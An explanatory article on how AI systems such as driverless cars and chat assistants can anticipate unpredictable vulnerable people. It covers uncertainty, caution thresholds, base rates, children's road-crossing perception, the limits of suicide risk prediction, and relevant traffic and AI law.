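# Designing AI to anticipate the unpredictable actions of vulnerable people

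## What does it mean to plan around unpredictable people?

Planning around unpredictable people means choosing an action based on an uncertain forecast of what they will do next, when a wrong choice could cause serious harm. Some AI systems have to do this. A self-driving car shares the street with small children, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers people who may be ill, frightened or very young.

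A vehicle double-parked outside a school blocks a passing car's view of the kerb, where a child may be standing. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV towards an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries. Five days after the collision, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby.

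An assistant might be helping someone cook with pasta, an egg and not much else when the person apologises for being slow and mentions not sleeping well. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write test conversations like this. Bad sleep is a risk cue, a remark that suggests danger mostly in combination with others. In one script, the same user also mentions a poor appetite, trouble concentrating, low motivation and withdrawing from other people. None of these remarks amounts to a crisis on its own, but the combination led the support workers to expect at least gentle signposting, meaning a suggestion that the user might look for help.

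The car and the assistant go through the same steps. Each has to detect the person, or a place or remark that might conceal a person in difficulty. It then estimates who the person is and what state they are in, such as whether they are a child or an adult, or a tired cook or someone with depression. It uses that estimate to predict what the person may do, chooses an action, and updates the estimate when new evidence comes in.

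*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the loop in a computer model of a human driver. The simulated driver approached a parked vehicle at 10 metres per second, assuming a 20% probability that a pedestrian was behind the vehicle and would step out. It slowed down, saw that nobody was there, and sped up again. When the researchers set the driver's assumed probability to zero, while still taking the true chance to be 20%, it went past at nearly full speed. In another run, the driver could also move sideways within its lane. It drifted left and could see behind the parked vehicle after about two seconds instead of three.

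The car drifts left because of how the model scores its plans. A plan scores higher if it leads to outcomes the driver prefers, such as a speed near the limit, gentle braking and no collision, and if it is likely to reveal what is hidden. With the probability of a hidden pedestrian set at zero, there was nothing to find out, and the car also stayed in the middle of its lane. False certainty removed both the caution and the search for evidence that could have corrected the error. The simulation is simple (a single possible pedestrian, who always steps out), so it illustrates the logic but provides little evidence about real streets.

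An assistant can ask a question to find out what is behind an obstacle, and it can also take earlier remarks into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for cases in which an ordinary-looking request takes on a different meaning after signs of distress. The company says it aims to add caution in such cases without overreacting in everyday chats.

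### Likelihood and severity

A vulnerable person is someone who, in a given situation, is more likely than most people to act unexpectedly, be badly hurt, or both. The term is narrower than "vulnerable road user", which covers anyone on the road without a vehicle's protection, including fit adult cyclists who ride predictably. For AI assistants, the corresponding term is "at-risk user", meaning someone who may be a minor, in distress, or exposed to serious harm.

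A person can fit one part of the definition without fitting the other. A frail man who crosses slowly at a green signal is easy to predict, but a collision that would bruise a younger man could kill him. A drunk thirty-year-old is hard to predict but no more easily hurt than most pedestrians. A small child is usually both unpredictable and easily hurt. Better forecasting helps protect the drunk adult, whereas the frail man needs the car to be moving slowly even when the forecast is good.

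The situation matters as much as the person. A child is vulnerable to traffic at the kerb but not in the classroom, and a user whose recipe request is harmless tonight may ask for something else next week.

### Variation and ignorance

A forecast about a person can be uncertain because people vary (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system has too little information about them (epistemic uncertainty). The same child on the same kerb will wait one morning and run the next, and no amount of data will remove that variation. But more data would ease the uncertainty of a system whose training data contained few children. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with hardly any data.

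*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) further divides the variation in human movement into uncertainty about where a person means to go and uncertainty about how they will move on the way. It attributes ignorance to limited training data, inputs that omit something important, and models too small to capture the pattern.

The distinction matters most when the system has time to act on it. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal without experiments, applies it to a home assistant that decides whether to act unprompted. Two actions may have the same predicted chance of pleasing the user, even though one prediction is based on a long record of that user and the other on the habits of the general population. Under the proposal, the assistant would go ahead with a reversible action when it has the long record,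 ask a question when it has little data about the user, and wait when a sensor is briefly unreliable. Asking repeatedly is pointless if the user has no fixed preference.

A car one second away from the parked SUV cannot ask for more information before choosing its speed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that when a system must decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant. This holds only if the system's probabilities are reliable. A forecaster is calibrated when events to which it gives a 90% probability happen nine times in ten, but Wang and colleagues report that motion predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or complex ones. This pattern is dangerous for vulnerable people because their behaviour is often rare in the data, so predictors may be overconfident about what they will do.

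### Two strategies

A system can try to predict a particular person's actions more accurately, or it can choose an action that is safe whatever the person might do. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) calls predictions for the first approach informative and those for the second robust, and notes that improving one quality weakens the other.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways for a robot to plan around a person walking in the same room. The first is to predict the person's path from a model of their goals. In the paper's example, the model assumes the person is heading for one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. A predictor that relies on such a model can be confident but wrong, and the robot may then plan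 an unsafe path. The second is to stay out of the person's reachable set, which is every position the person could physically occupy by a given time. This requires no guess about goals, but it rules out a lot of space. If a child can run at 4 metres per second in any direction, they could be anywhere within 4 metres after one second and anywhere within 12 metres after three. The second area is nine times as large and covers most of an ordinary street, so a car that had to stay out of it could hardly move.

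Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the same dilemma in traffic, where planners that ignore uncertainty can underestimate the risk and planners that assume the worst lose too much efficiency. Several planning methods lie between these extremes. Theirs keeps a backup manoeuvre ready alongside the normal one. Bansal and colleagues instead discard the actions their model rates as very unlikely and treat the rest as equally possible. This could fail with children, because a sudden dash into the road may fall below the cut-off.

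A conversation has no equivalent of a top running speed, so an assistant cannot strictly bound what a user might do. It can still prefer a reply that would be acceptable whoever the user is. If someone asks for a recipe and mentions bad nights, for example, giving the recipe and adding a kind sentence about the nights suits a tired cook and does no harm to someone with depression. This approach fails when the requested information is useful to most people but dangerous to a few, because no single reply suits everyone and the assistant has to estimate who is asking.

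### The caution threshold

How likely must a harmful action be before caution is worth its price? Let caution cost C every time the system uses it, whether or not anything would have happened. Let H be the harm that follows if the person does the dangerous thing and the system was not cautious, and let p be the probability that they do it. Caution then costs C for certain, and carrying on as normal costs pH on average. Caution is the cheaper course when

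C < pH, that is, when p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the caution threshold. If the harm is a thousand times as bad as the downside of caution, the threshold is 0.1%. A car that follows the rule slows for a child who has a one in 500 chance of running out, and on 499 of 500 such occasions the passengers will see nothing that explains the delay. Each cautious action has its own threshold. Easing off the accelerator has little downside, so it is justified at a very low probability, while an emergency stop has a larger downside and needs a higher probability.

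The rule comes from weather forecasting and medicine, where its assumptions are well known. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies it to the decision to protect a road against ice. The study does not adopt the ratio as a working threshold because the derivation assumes a perfectly calibrated forecast and a choice between just two actions. A car can travel at many speeds, and a predictor that gives a probability of 0.05% when the true probability is 0.5% will always be below a 0.1% threshold when it should be above it.

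The simple form also assumes that caution always works. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) examines the medical version, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. When treatment prevents only part of the harm, the threshold rises in proportion. In the example, if slowing down averts half the expected harm, the threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

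Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same factor in both the probability and the harm. This mistake is easy to make with vulnerable people. If p is the probability of a *serious* injury, it is already higher for a frail pedestrian, so H must not be raised for frailty too.

They also weight the harms of treatment against those of the disease by how much the patient minds each. In medicine one person usually bears both, but on the street the passengers bear the delay and the child bears the injury. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and the formula doesn't specify how. C can also be more than an inconvenience. Engström and colleagues note that an overcautious car can surprise other road users, which could affect safety.

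### Base rate, precision and recall

The probability p depends heavily on the base rate, or how common a condition or action is in the whole group being watched. The base rate is usually low for the dangers that matter most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 15 in every 10,000, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

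Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 80% of those 15 and, wrongly, for 1% of everyone else. (Both percentages are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Not at risk | 100 | 9,885 | 9,985 |

Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 12 of 15, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 12 of 112, or about 11%. A detector that wrongly flags only one safe user in a hundred still gives mostly false alarms, because safe users far outnumber real cases. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases and accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

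Whether 11% precision is good enough depends on the caution threshold. Suppose that missing an at-risk user is a thousand times as bad as one unneeded careful reply, and that a careful reply always averts the harm. Treating nobody with care is then as bad as giving 15,000 careful replies, and treating everybody with care means giving 10,000. Following the alarms is as bad as giving 3,112, because it involves 112 careful replies and three missed users. If a careful reply were so intrusive that it did a fifth as much harm as missing an at-risk user, the threshold would be 20%, and following the same alarms would do more harm than good. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general condition for weather warnings. In terms of precision, acting on alarms is better than never acting only if their precision is higher than the caution threshold,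 C/H.

Precision also depends on how often pedestrians step into the road, which varies by place and time. If 200 of 10,000 pedestrians do so instead of 15, a detector with the same error rates gives 160 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of 62%. This is a reason for a car to treat a school street differently at drop-off time than at midnight.

Evidence can raise the probability that a particular person is at risk far above the base rate. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out when it is correct to multiply odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The pieces of evidence must be independent both among people who are at risk and among those who are not. Suppose each of five passing remarks is three times as common among at-risk users as among others. Starting from 0.15%, one remark raises the probability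 to about 0.45%, and all five raise it to about 27%. The true figure would probably be lower, since bad sleep, poor appetite and poor concentration tend to occur together in anyone with the flu. Even so, remarks that are minor individually can together justify a firm response.

All of this minimises the average loss, but an operator may care more about the worst month. Stephenson works through an example with 30 daily warnings of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protection against it. The average loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of safe days. Minimising the loss that only one month in a hundred would exceed requires false alarms on 23% of safe days.

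## Why are children and people in distress hard to predict?

A child at the kerb often acts on a mistaken view of the traffic, and an observer cannot see the mistake. A person in distress may feel quite different by evening than they did that morning, and may tell nobody. Researchers know a good deal about how often people in each group come to harm, but much less about what any one of them will do next.

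### Children at the kerb

To cross safely, a pedestrian has to notice that a car is approaching and judge whether there is time. The main visual cue is looming, the growth of the car's image in the eye. If a car of width S is z metres away and moving at speed v, its image grows at a rate of about Sv/z². At a given distance, then, a faster car looms more. But a pedestrian who needs t seconds to cross has to decide while the car is still t seconds away, which puts it at a distance of vt. The looming rate becomes

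S/(vt²).

When two cars are the same number of seconds away, the image of the faster one grows more slowly. For a car 1.725 metres wide and five seconds away, the image grows by 0.44 degrees per second at 20 miles per hour and by only 0.22 at 40. The faster car is further away, so it looks smaller and can seem to be standing still.

Psychologists in London measured how much looming, the growth of an approaching object's image, children need to detect an approach. They showed 111 schoolchildren aged 6 to 11 and 27 adults a car on a screen for a fifth of a second and asked whether it had grown or stayed the same size. When the children looked straight at a car that only grew, they could detect an approach at more than 50 mph. The psychologists then made the image drift sideways as it grew, as it would if the viewer's head moved. With this drift, children of all ages detected the approach reliably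 only below about 25 mph, slower than the 34 mph average for traffic outside their schools. Adults managed close to 40 mph.

At a real roadside, a child can look for longer than a fifth of a second and can hear the engine, but may still look at a car, think it is stationary and step out. In *Reduced looming sensitivity in primary school children with Developmental Co-ordination Disorder*, Purcell, Wann and colleagues report that children with this disorder, which affects how they coordinate their movements, are even less sensitive to an approaching car. Parents interviewed for *Roadside experiences of parents of children with developmental coordination disorder* said their children turned their heads both ways before crossing but struggled to interpret what they saw. Turning to look is therefore weak evidence that a child has taken the car into account.

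A child may choose a sensible gap in traffic and still cross it badly. In *Children's Perception of Gap Affordances*, Plumert, Kearney and Cremer (2004) put 10- and 12-year-olds and adults on a stationary bicycle in a simulated street with cross traffic. The children chose gaps of the same size as the adults did but had less time to spare when they cleared the path of the oncoming car. The difference lay in how they crossed, so a predictor based only on which gaps children accept would miss it.

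*Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations* reports that children's attention in a simple crossing task reaches an adult level at about age 11. Younger children's gaze was more scattered and went more often to things irrelevant to crossing, and they made riskier decisions when gaps in traffic were short. Traffic came from only one direction, so the age may be higher on a two-way street. The age also depends on the skill. Plumert's 12-year-olds still did worse than adults, and the 10-year-olds did no better than the 6-year-olds in the looming test with sideways drift.

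Some children cross the road without choosing a gap in traffic. In the same interviews, parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said their children tend to run or walk straight across, attending only to the place they want to reach. Several called this "tunnel vision". These accounts illustrate poor impulse control, but they do not show how common it is, because they come from parents of children with a known difficulty.

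A parked vehicle can hide a running child until the child is almost in a car's path. A child who comes into view one metre from that path, running at 4 metres per second, reaches it in a quarter of a second. A car at 30 mph covers more than three metres in that time. In *Proactive Prediction of Child Pedestrian Trajectories Using Trajectory Unified Transformer (TUTR) Models*, Yoo, Park and colleagues trained a path predictor on 519 re-enacted videos of six kinds of risky behaviour by children near schools. The model's average error in position was almost the same for all six, but it could give an accurate path a low probability. The scores imply that the predicted path closest to the child's real one got a probability of about 90% for jaywalkers, but nearer 20% for children who suddenly appeared.

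*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) draws on earlier studies to contrast children, who accept shorter gaps in traffic and behave less predictably, with older adults, who walk more slowly and take longer to decide. A system can easily allow for slow walking once it has noticed it. A pedestrian crosses a 5.4-metre road in 4.5 seconds at 1.2 metres per second, and in 6.75 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. A car at 30 mph travels about 30 metres in those extra 2.25 seconds. A slow decision is harder to detect, because someone standing still at the kerb may be letting the car pass or may still be deciding.

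### Distress that changes within hours

In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) asked 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year and 36 psychiatric in-patients to rate their suicidal thoughts several times a day. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least one standard deviation from the rating a few hours earlier, and nearly everyone had at least one change that large. Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell over a few hours. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were, but were of limited use for predicting the next change in those thoughts.

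Suicidal thoughts can lead to action even more quickly. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. People may misremember a crisis, and those who survive may differ from those who die. But if their answers are even roughly right, an accurate assessment of someone's risk can be out of date within hours.

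### What people leave unsaid

An observer also depends on what the person reveals. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* notes that patients often conceal or deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt, or cannot assess their own emotional state accurately. People often hold back about less serious problems too. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British general practitioners in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. The patients tended to leave out worries about a possible diagnosis and facts about their social circumstances.

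Disclosure often comes late and depends on the listener. Peart and colleagues also describe interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse. Some had chosen their moment to tell a friend or relative. Others had not planned to say anything until they reached a turning point or somebody noticed something was wrong and asked. A dismissive answer from a doctor can put a woman off seeking help again. A machine may have an advantage here, because people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing than people who thought a human was controlling it.

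The signs also vary from person to person. In a US survey that Peart and colleagues cite, angry outbursts, misuse of drink or drugs, and risk-taking were all more common among men. When the researchers added these signs to the standard symptoms, 33% of men and 31% of women met the criteria for depression. A listener who waits for someone to say they are sad will miss some of those men.

Specialists in suicide prevention advise getting immediate help for acute warning signs, such as a threat of suicide, and contacting a mental health professional about broader ones, such as withdrawal or changes in sleep. Professionals who see only one sign at a time can underestimate the danger. Peart and colleagues cite six British reviews of domestic homicides in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. An assistant that weighs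 each message separately can make the same error.

### Known groups, unknown individuals

Even a trained expert with all the facts might not do much better. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017), a meta-analysis, pooled 3,428 effect sizes from 365 studies that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in fifty years of research.

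People in distress are hard to predict partly because the known risk factors for suicide are common. Of the British mental health patients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023, 47% lived alone and 46% were unemployed, according to NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026). But a great many people who live alone or are unemployed will never attempt suicide. These factors also tend to last for months or years, so they are poor predictors of a danger that can change within hours.

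The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) collects data on patients in the UK who die by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Of 1,538 such patients who died in 2015, clinicians had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their final contact. Peart and colleagues quote this figure from NCISH's *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (2018), which takes it from the inquiry's 2017 annual report. Mind's *National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Homicide report shows decreasing suicide rates* gives the year of the deaths. For 2013 to 2023, NCISH gives 81% and reports no change over the period, which is hard to reconcile with 88% in 2015. On either figure, clinicians had seen little immediate danger in at least four out of five patients.

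The 88% counts only patients who died, so it isn't the clinicians' error rate. It leaves out the far larger number whom clinicians rated low and who lived. Suicide is rare enough that a figure like this would appear even if the ratings were informative. *Can risk assessment predict suicide in secondary mental healthcare?* followed 13,758 patients in south London who had full risk assessments, of whom 81 died by suicide. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff had rated 688 of the patients (5%) as high risk, and that 16 of the 81 deaths were in that group. The high-risk patients would be nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest (2.3% against 0.5%). Yet 80% of the deaths would still be among patients rated low, and 672 of the 688 rated high would survive.

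Risk ratings are poor predictors of who will die by suicide. A meta-analysis quoted in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* estimated that as few as 3% of "ultra-high-risk" in-patients would die by suicide in the year after discharge, while about 60% of the deaths would be among patients rated at lower risk. NCISH cites a pooled precision of 5% for risk scales, meaning that about 5% of the people they rated as high risk went on to die by suicide. Another meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found that the algorithms did no better than the older scales. They gave a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after self-harm. Most of the studies it covered were of poor or unclear quality, so better data might still help.

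We can know a group's risk well without being able to predict what any one member will do next. Across the UK, NCISH counted 301 suicides in the first week after discharge from a psychiatric hospital and 87 in the tenth. Over the first three months, the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 discharges, or about one in 720. A hospital can be sure that this period is dangerous and still be unable to tell which patients will die.

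Under the caution threshold, the risk scales' 5% precision is easily enough to justify a phone call, but it is weak grounds for detaining somebody. The more serious danger is that patients whom staff rate as low risk may miss out on help if a service uses the rating to decide who gets it.

### Protection without prediction

NHS England's guidance *Staying safe from suicide* now tells staff not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk, either to predict suicide or to decide who should get treatment. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and write a risk formulation, which is an account of the person's particular risks and triggers and how these interact. When NCISH collected the main assessment tool from each of the UK's 85 mental health services, it found that in 94% of them the score or outcome determined how staff managed the patient. A clinician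 interviewed for the same study said "Your job is not to predict who will die", and saw the job as engaging helpfully with the problem the patient brought.

Other measures protect everybody in a dangerous situation, whatever their rating. NCISH's *Annual report 2017* (University of Manchester, 2017) recommended that services follow up patients within three days of leaving hospital if possible. It also recommended safer ward surroundings, care plans for patients on leave and better monitoring of exits. Removing hazards from a ward protects patients even if they hide suicidal thoughts.

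The results are encouraging but mixed. The number of in-patients who died by suicide fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, and the rate per admission fell by 35%, although neither has fallen further since 2020. It is not possible to tell from national figures how much of the fall came from safer wards. The share of in-patient deaths that happened on the ward itself rose from 36% in 2013–2016 to 47% in 2020–2023, partly because of dangers that earlier safety work had not removed. In the first week after discharge, deaths used to peak on the third and fifth days and now peak on the fourth and sixth. The numbers are small, but NCISH is concerned that early follow-up may have postponed some deaths without preventing them.

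A low speed limit outside a school similarly helps protect both children who misjudge a gap in traffic and children who never look, without anyone having to tell them apart. Children's risk of a pedestrian accident is nearly three times as high where average speeds exceed 25 mph as where they are lower, and researchers have linked a reduction to 20 mph with half as many deaths and serious injuries among 6- to 11-year-olds. At 20 mph, a car five seconds away also appears to grow fast enough for the average child in the London tests to notice that it is coming.

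## What do law and safety standards require?

A speed limit outside a school applies to every driver, whether or not a child is there. Other traffic rules depend on who is near the road, and they determine how much erratic behaviour a driver must anticipate. Makers of automated cars are subject to these rules and to others specific to them. The statutes on chat assistants are newer, and most of the duties they impose begin only when a user says something alarming.

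### When a driver may trust a pedestrian

German courts apply a principle of trust, which lets a road user who obeys the rules assume that others will too, unless something in view suggests otherwise. Some assumption like this is necessary to keep traffic moving.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, limited how far drivers may trust pedestrians to stop for them in a case about a man who ran in front of a car on a bridge one night in June 2014. He came from the driver's left, on a road about 12.5 metres wide. A lower court had cleared the driver, reasoning that nobody need expect a pedestrian to continue past the centre line when a car is already close. The BGH rejected this reasoning in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023), holding that drivers must watch the full width of the road. On the facts the judges had to assume, the driver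 could have seen the man from his first step, and the man was running, had not paused and had given no sign of noticing the car.

An expert estimated the man's speed at 12 to 18 km/h. At that speed he needed 1.25 to 1.9 seconds to reach the middle of the road, and the driver should have started adjusting in that time. The BGH sent the case back for a new decision without settling whether the driver has to pay. Its ruling shows that trust is only a starting assumption, which a driver must give up when the evidence contradicts it.

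Section 3(2a) of the German road traffic regulations, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry), sets a stricter rule for driving near children, older people and people needing help. Drivers must rule out any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Read literally, this allows no level of risk. The preceding subsection forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that traffic cannot flow, so the regulations also address the disruption that too much caution can cause.

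The lower court in the bridge case thought that, under section 3(2a), even a child or an older person must give some concrete sign of being about to break the rules before a driver has to react. The BGH did not rule on that point, but it had decided in 1993 that a road sign can be enough. According to the headnote in HVBG's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* (1994), a sign warning of children obliges drivers to expect a child to run out suddenly, in principle at any hour, and to be ready to brake as if the danger were already concrete. The duty applies even when no child is visible.

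Austrian law sets out both the principle that drivers may rely on others to behave properly and the exceptions to it. According to the text on JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, drivers may not rely on this from children, people with a white stick or yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose conduct plainly shows that they cannot understand the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. The last group would include a drunk man staggering along the kerb. The list does not mention older people as such.

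In OGH (1970), Austria's Supreme Court held that a driver approaching children who are walking at the roadside must slow almost to walking pace, and that 40 km/h is too fast. Assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs roughly 20 metres to stop from 40 km/h and just over 2 metres from 7 km/h. An automated car might react in half the time, but it would still need more than 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h.

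All these exceptions require the driver to recognise who is there. An automated car that mistakes a child for a short adult will wrongly rely on the child to behave as an adult would.

### The careful and competent driver

The Highway Code gives British drivers much the same advice. Its chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* warns that pedestrians, especially children, may step unexpectedly into the road. It advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children are "more interested in ice cream than traffic". It also says that a pedestrian hit at 20 mph has a one in 20 chance of being killed. The law requires drivers to stop for a school crossing patrol. Most of the other rules are advice, although a court can consider a breach when deciding whether someone drove badly.

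The ice cream van and the German warning sign both mark the kind of place where a driver should slow down even before anyone has detected a child.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles for automated cars, which must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government published a draft in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 3, cars should predict hazards as well as respond to them. Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users and be considerate around people including children, older adults and disabled people. The consultation was due to run until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

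Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replied that such a driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It added that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a stricter British rule could delay cars that would save lives. The dispute matters less than it seems for a child hidden behind a parked van, because no ordinary camera can see through the van. Most of the protection comes from approaching slowly, which a careful human can also do.

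The draft also sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Too few self-driving cars operate in Britain to produce statistically reliable results, so officials would judge how the cars behave instead. An average could also hide harm to one group, because a fleet could cut injuries overall while injuring more children. To address this, Principle 6 says cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not say how large an increase would be disproportionate.

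### Rules written for automated cars

The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles comes closer to covering the case of a hidden child. It requires "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could be imminent, for instance with pedestrians or cyclists, whether or not anything blocks the car's view of them. In an emergency, the car must be able to handle every "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenario in the conditions it was built for. Engineers still have to turn that phrase into assumptions about how people move, and the IEEE 2846 standard is meant to help them do so.

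The regulation says that a car's strategy for avoiding a collision should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. It also says that if a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the car must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. These seemingly contradictory clauses are compatible if the first governs ordinary caution and the second governs forced choices. Under this reading, a car may slow down more for a child than for an adult, but may not choose to hit an old man because he is old.

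ETSC's *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities* objected that the EU's draft test rules assumed walking and cycling speeds below those of most people. If a test involves only slow walkers, a car can pass it without showing that it could stop for a running child.

The European Commission's newer *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, appears stricter. It requires these cars to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, and many of the tests use an object of that size. Those tests show whether a car can avoid a toddler only if the specified object is that small. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

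The United Nations adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The UN adopted identical rules under two international agreements, which may explain the different dates.

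The draft set general duties, with no numerical performance limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to relevant objects and events.

Proposals for the guidance that accompanies the regulation explicitly mention children. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify understanding of the term "other road user"* would divide road users into those who know the traffic rules and those, such as children and animals, who "cannot be expected to respond predictably" to rules or vehicle signals. If regulators accept it, a manufacturer would have to cover both groups in its safety case and could no longer assume that all pedestrians behave like sensible adults. GlobalAutoRegs' companion *Proposal to add children and animals to safety-revelent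 object examples* would add both to a list of objects the system must take into account, including when they are under the vehicle.

None of this binds American manufacturers. Sidley notes that the United States had no equivalent federal regulation in March 2026 and would almost certainly not adopt the UN text. The federal regulator, NHTSA, requested comments on the draft in a notice titled *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which mentioned neither pedestrians nor children. NHTSA can still investigate after a collision, as it did in Santa Monica.

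Some US states have a traffic rule much like Austria's. Arizona and Texas, where robotaxis carry passengers, both require drivers to take proper precautions on observing a child or a confused or incapacitated person on the road. This duty doesn't cover a child hidden behind a double-parked SUV, because the driver hasn't observed the child, but the general duty to drive with due care still applies.

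### Assistants: duties triggered by what a user says

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a developer's good intentions are not a defence. But an assistant that merely fails to notice a user's distress has not obviously exploited it. A person who is grieving or frightened also may not fit any of the three categories, although lasting depression may count as a disability.

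Article 9(9) deals with foresight more directly, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This duty depends on the system's legal category, whatever its users say. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, for school admissions, and for inferring emotions from a face or voice. It does not cover general-purpose chat assistants, even those that infer distress from typed words. Cars fall under vehicle law instead. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

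Two American states have gone further for companion chatbots, systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Under New York's law, in effect since November 2025, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and must refer that user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. From July 2027, operators must report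 each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue. Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and also requires a protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm.

### Do these laws miss indirect distress?

Peart and colleagues object that the New York and California laws cover only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and so miss distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. This is largely true of the conversations in their own tests. The user who wanted a pasta recipe and mentioned sleeping badly has not expressed a suicidal thought, and neither have most users who describe an abusive partner. The laws therefore don't require a referral in these cases, even if the pattern might be clear to a support worker.

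The objection is weaker for veiled remarks about suicide itself. Neither statute requires the user to say "suicide", and a court could find that a hint was an expression of suicidal ideation. New York's duty to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation would mean little if it covered only obvious statements. California's duty to prevent harmful output doesn't depend on the user's words.

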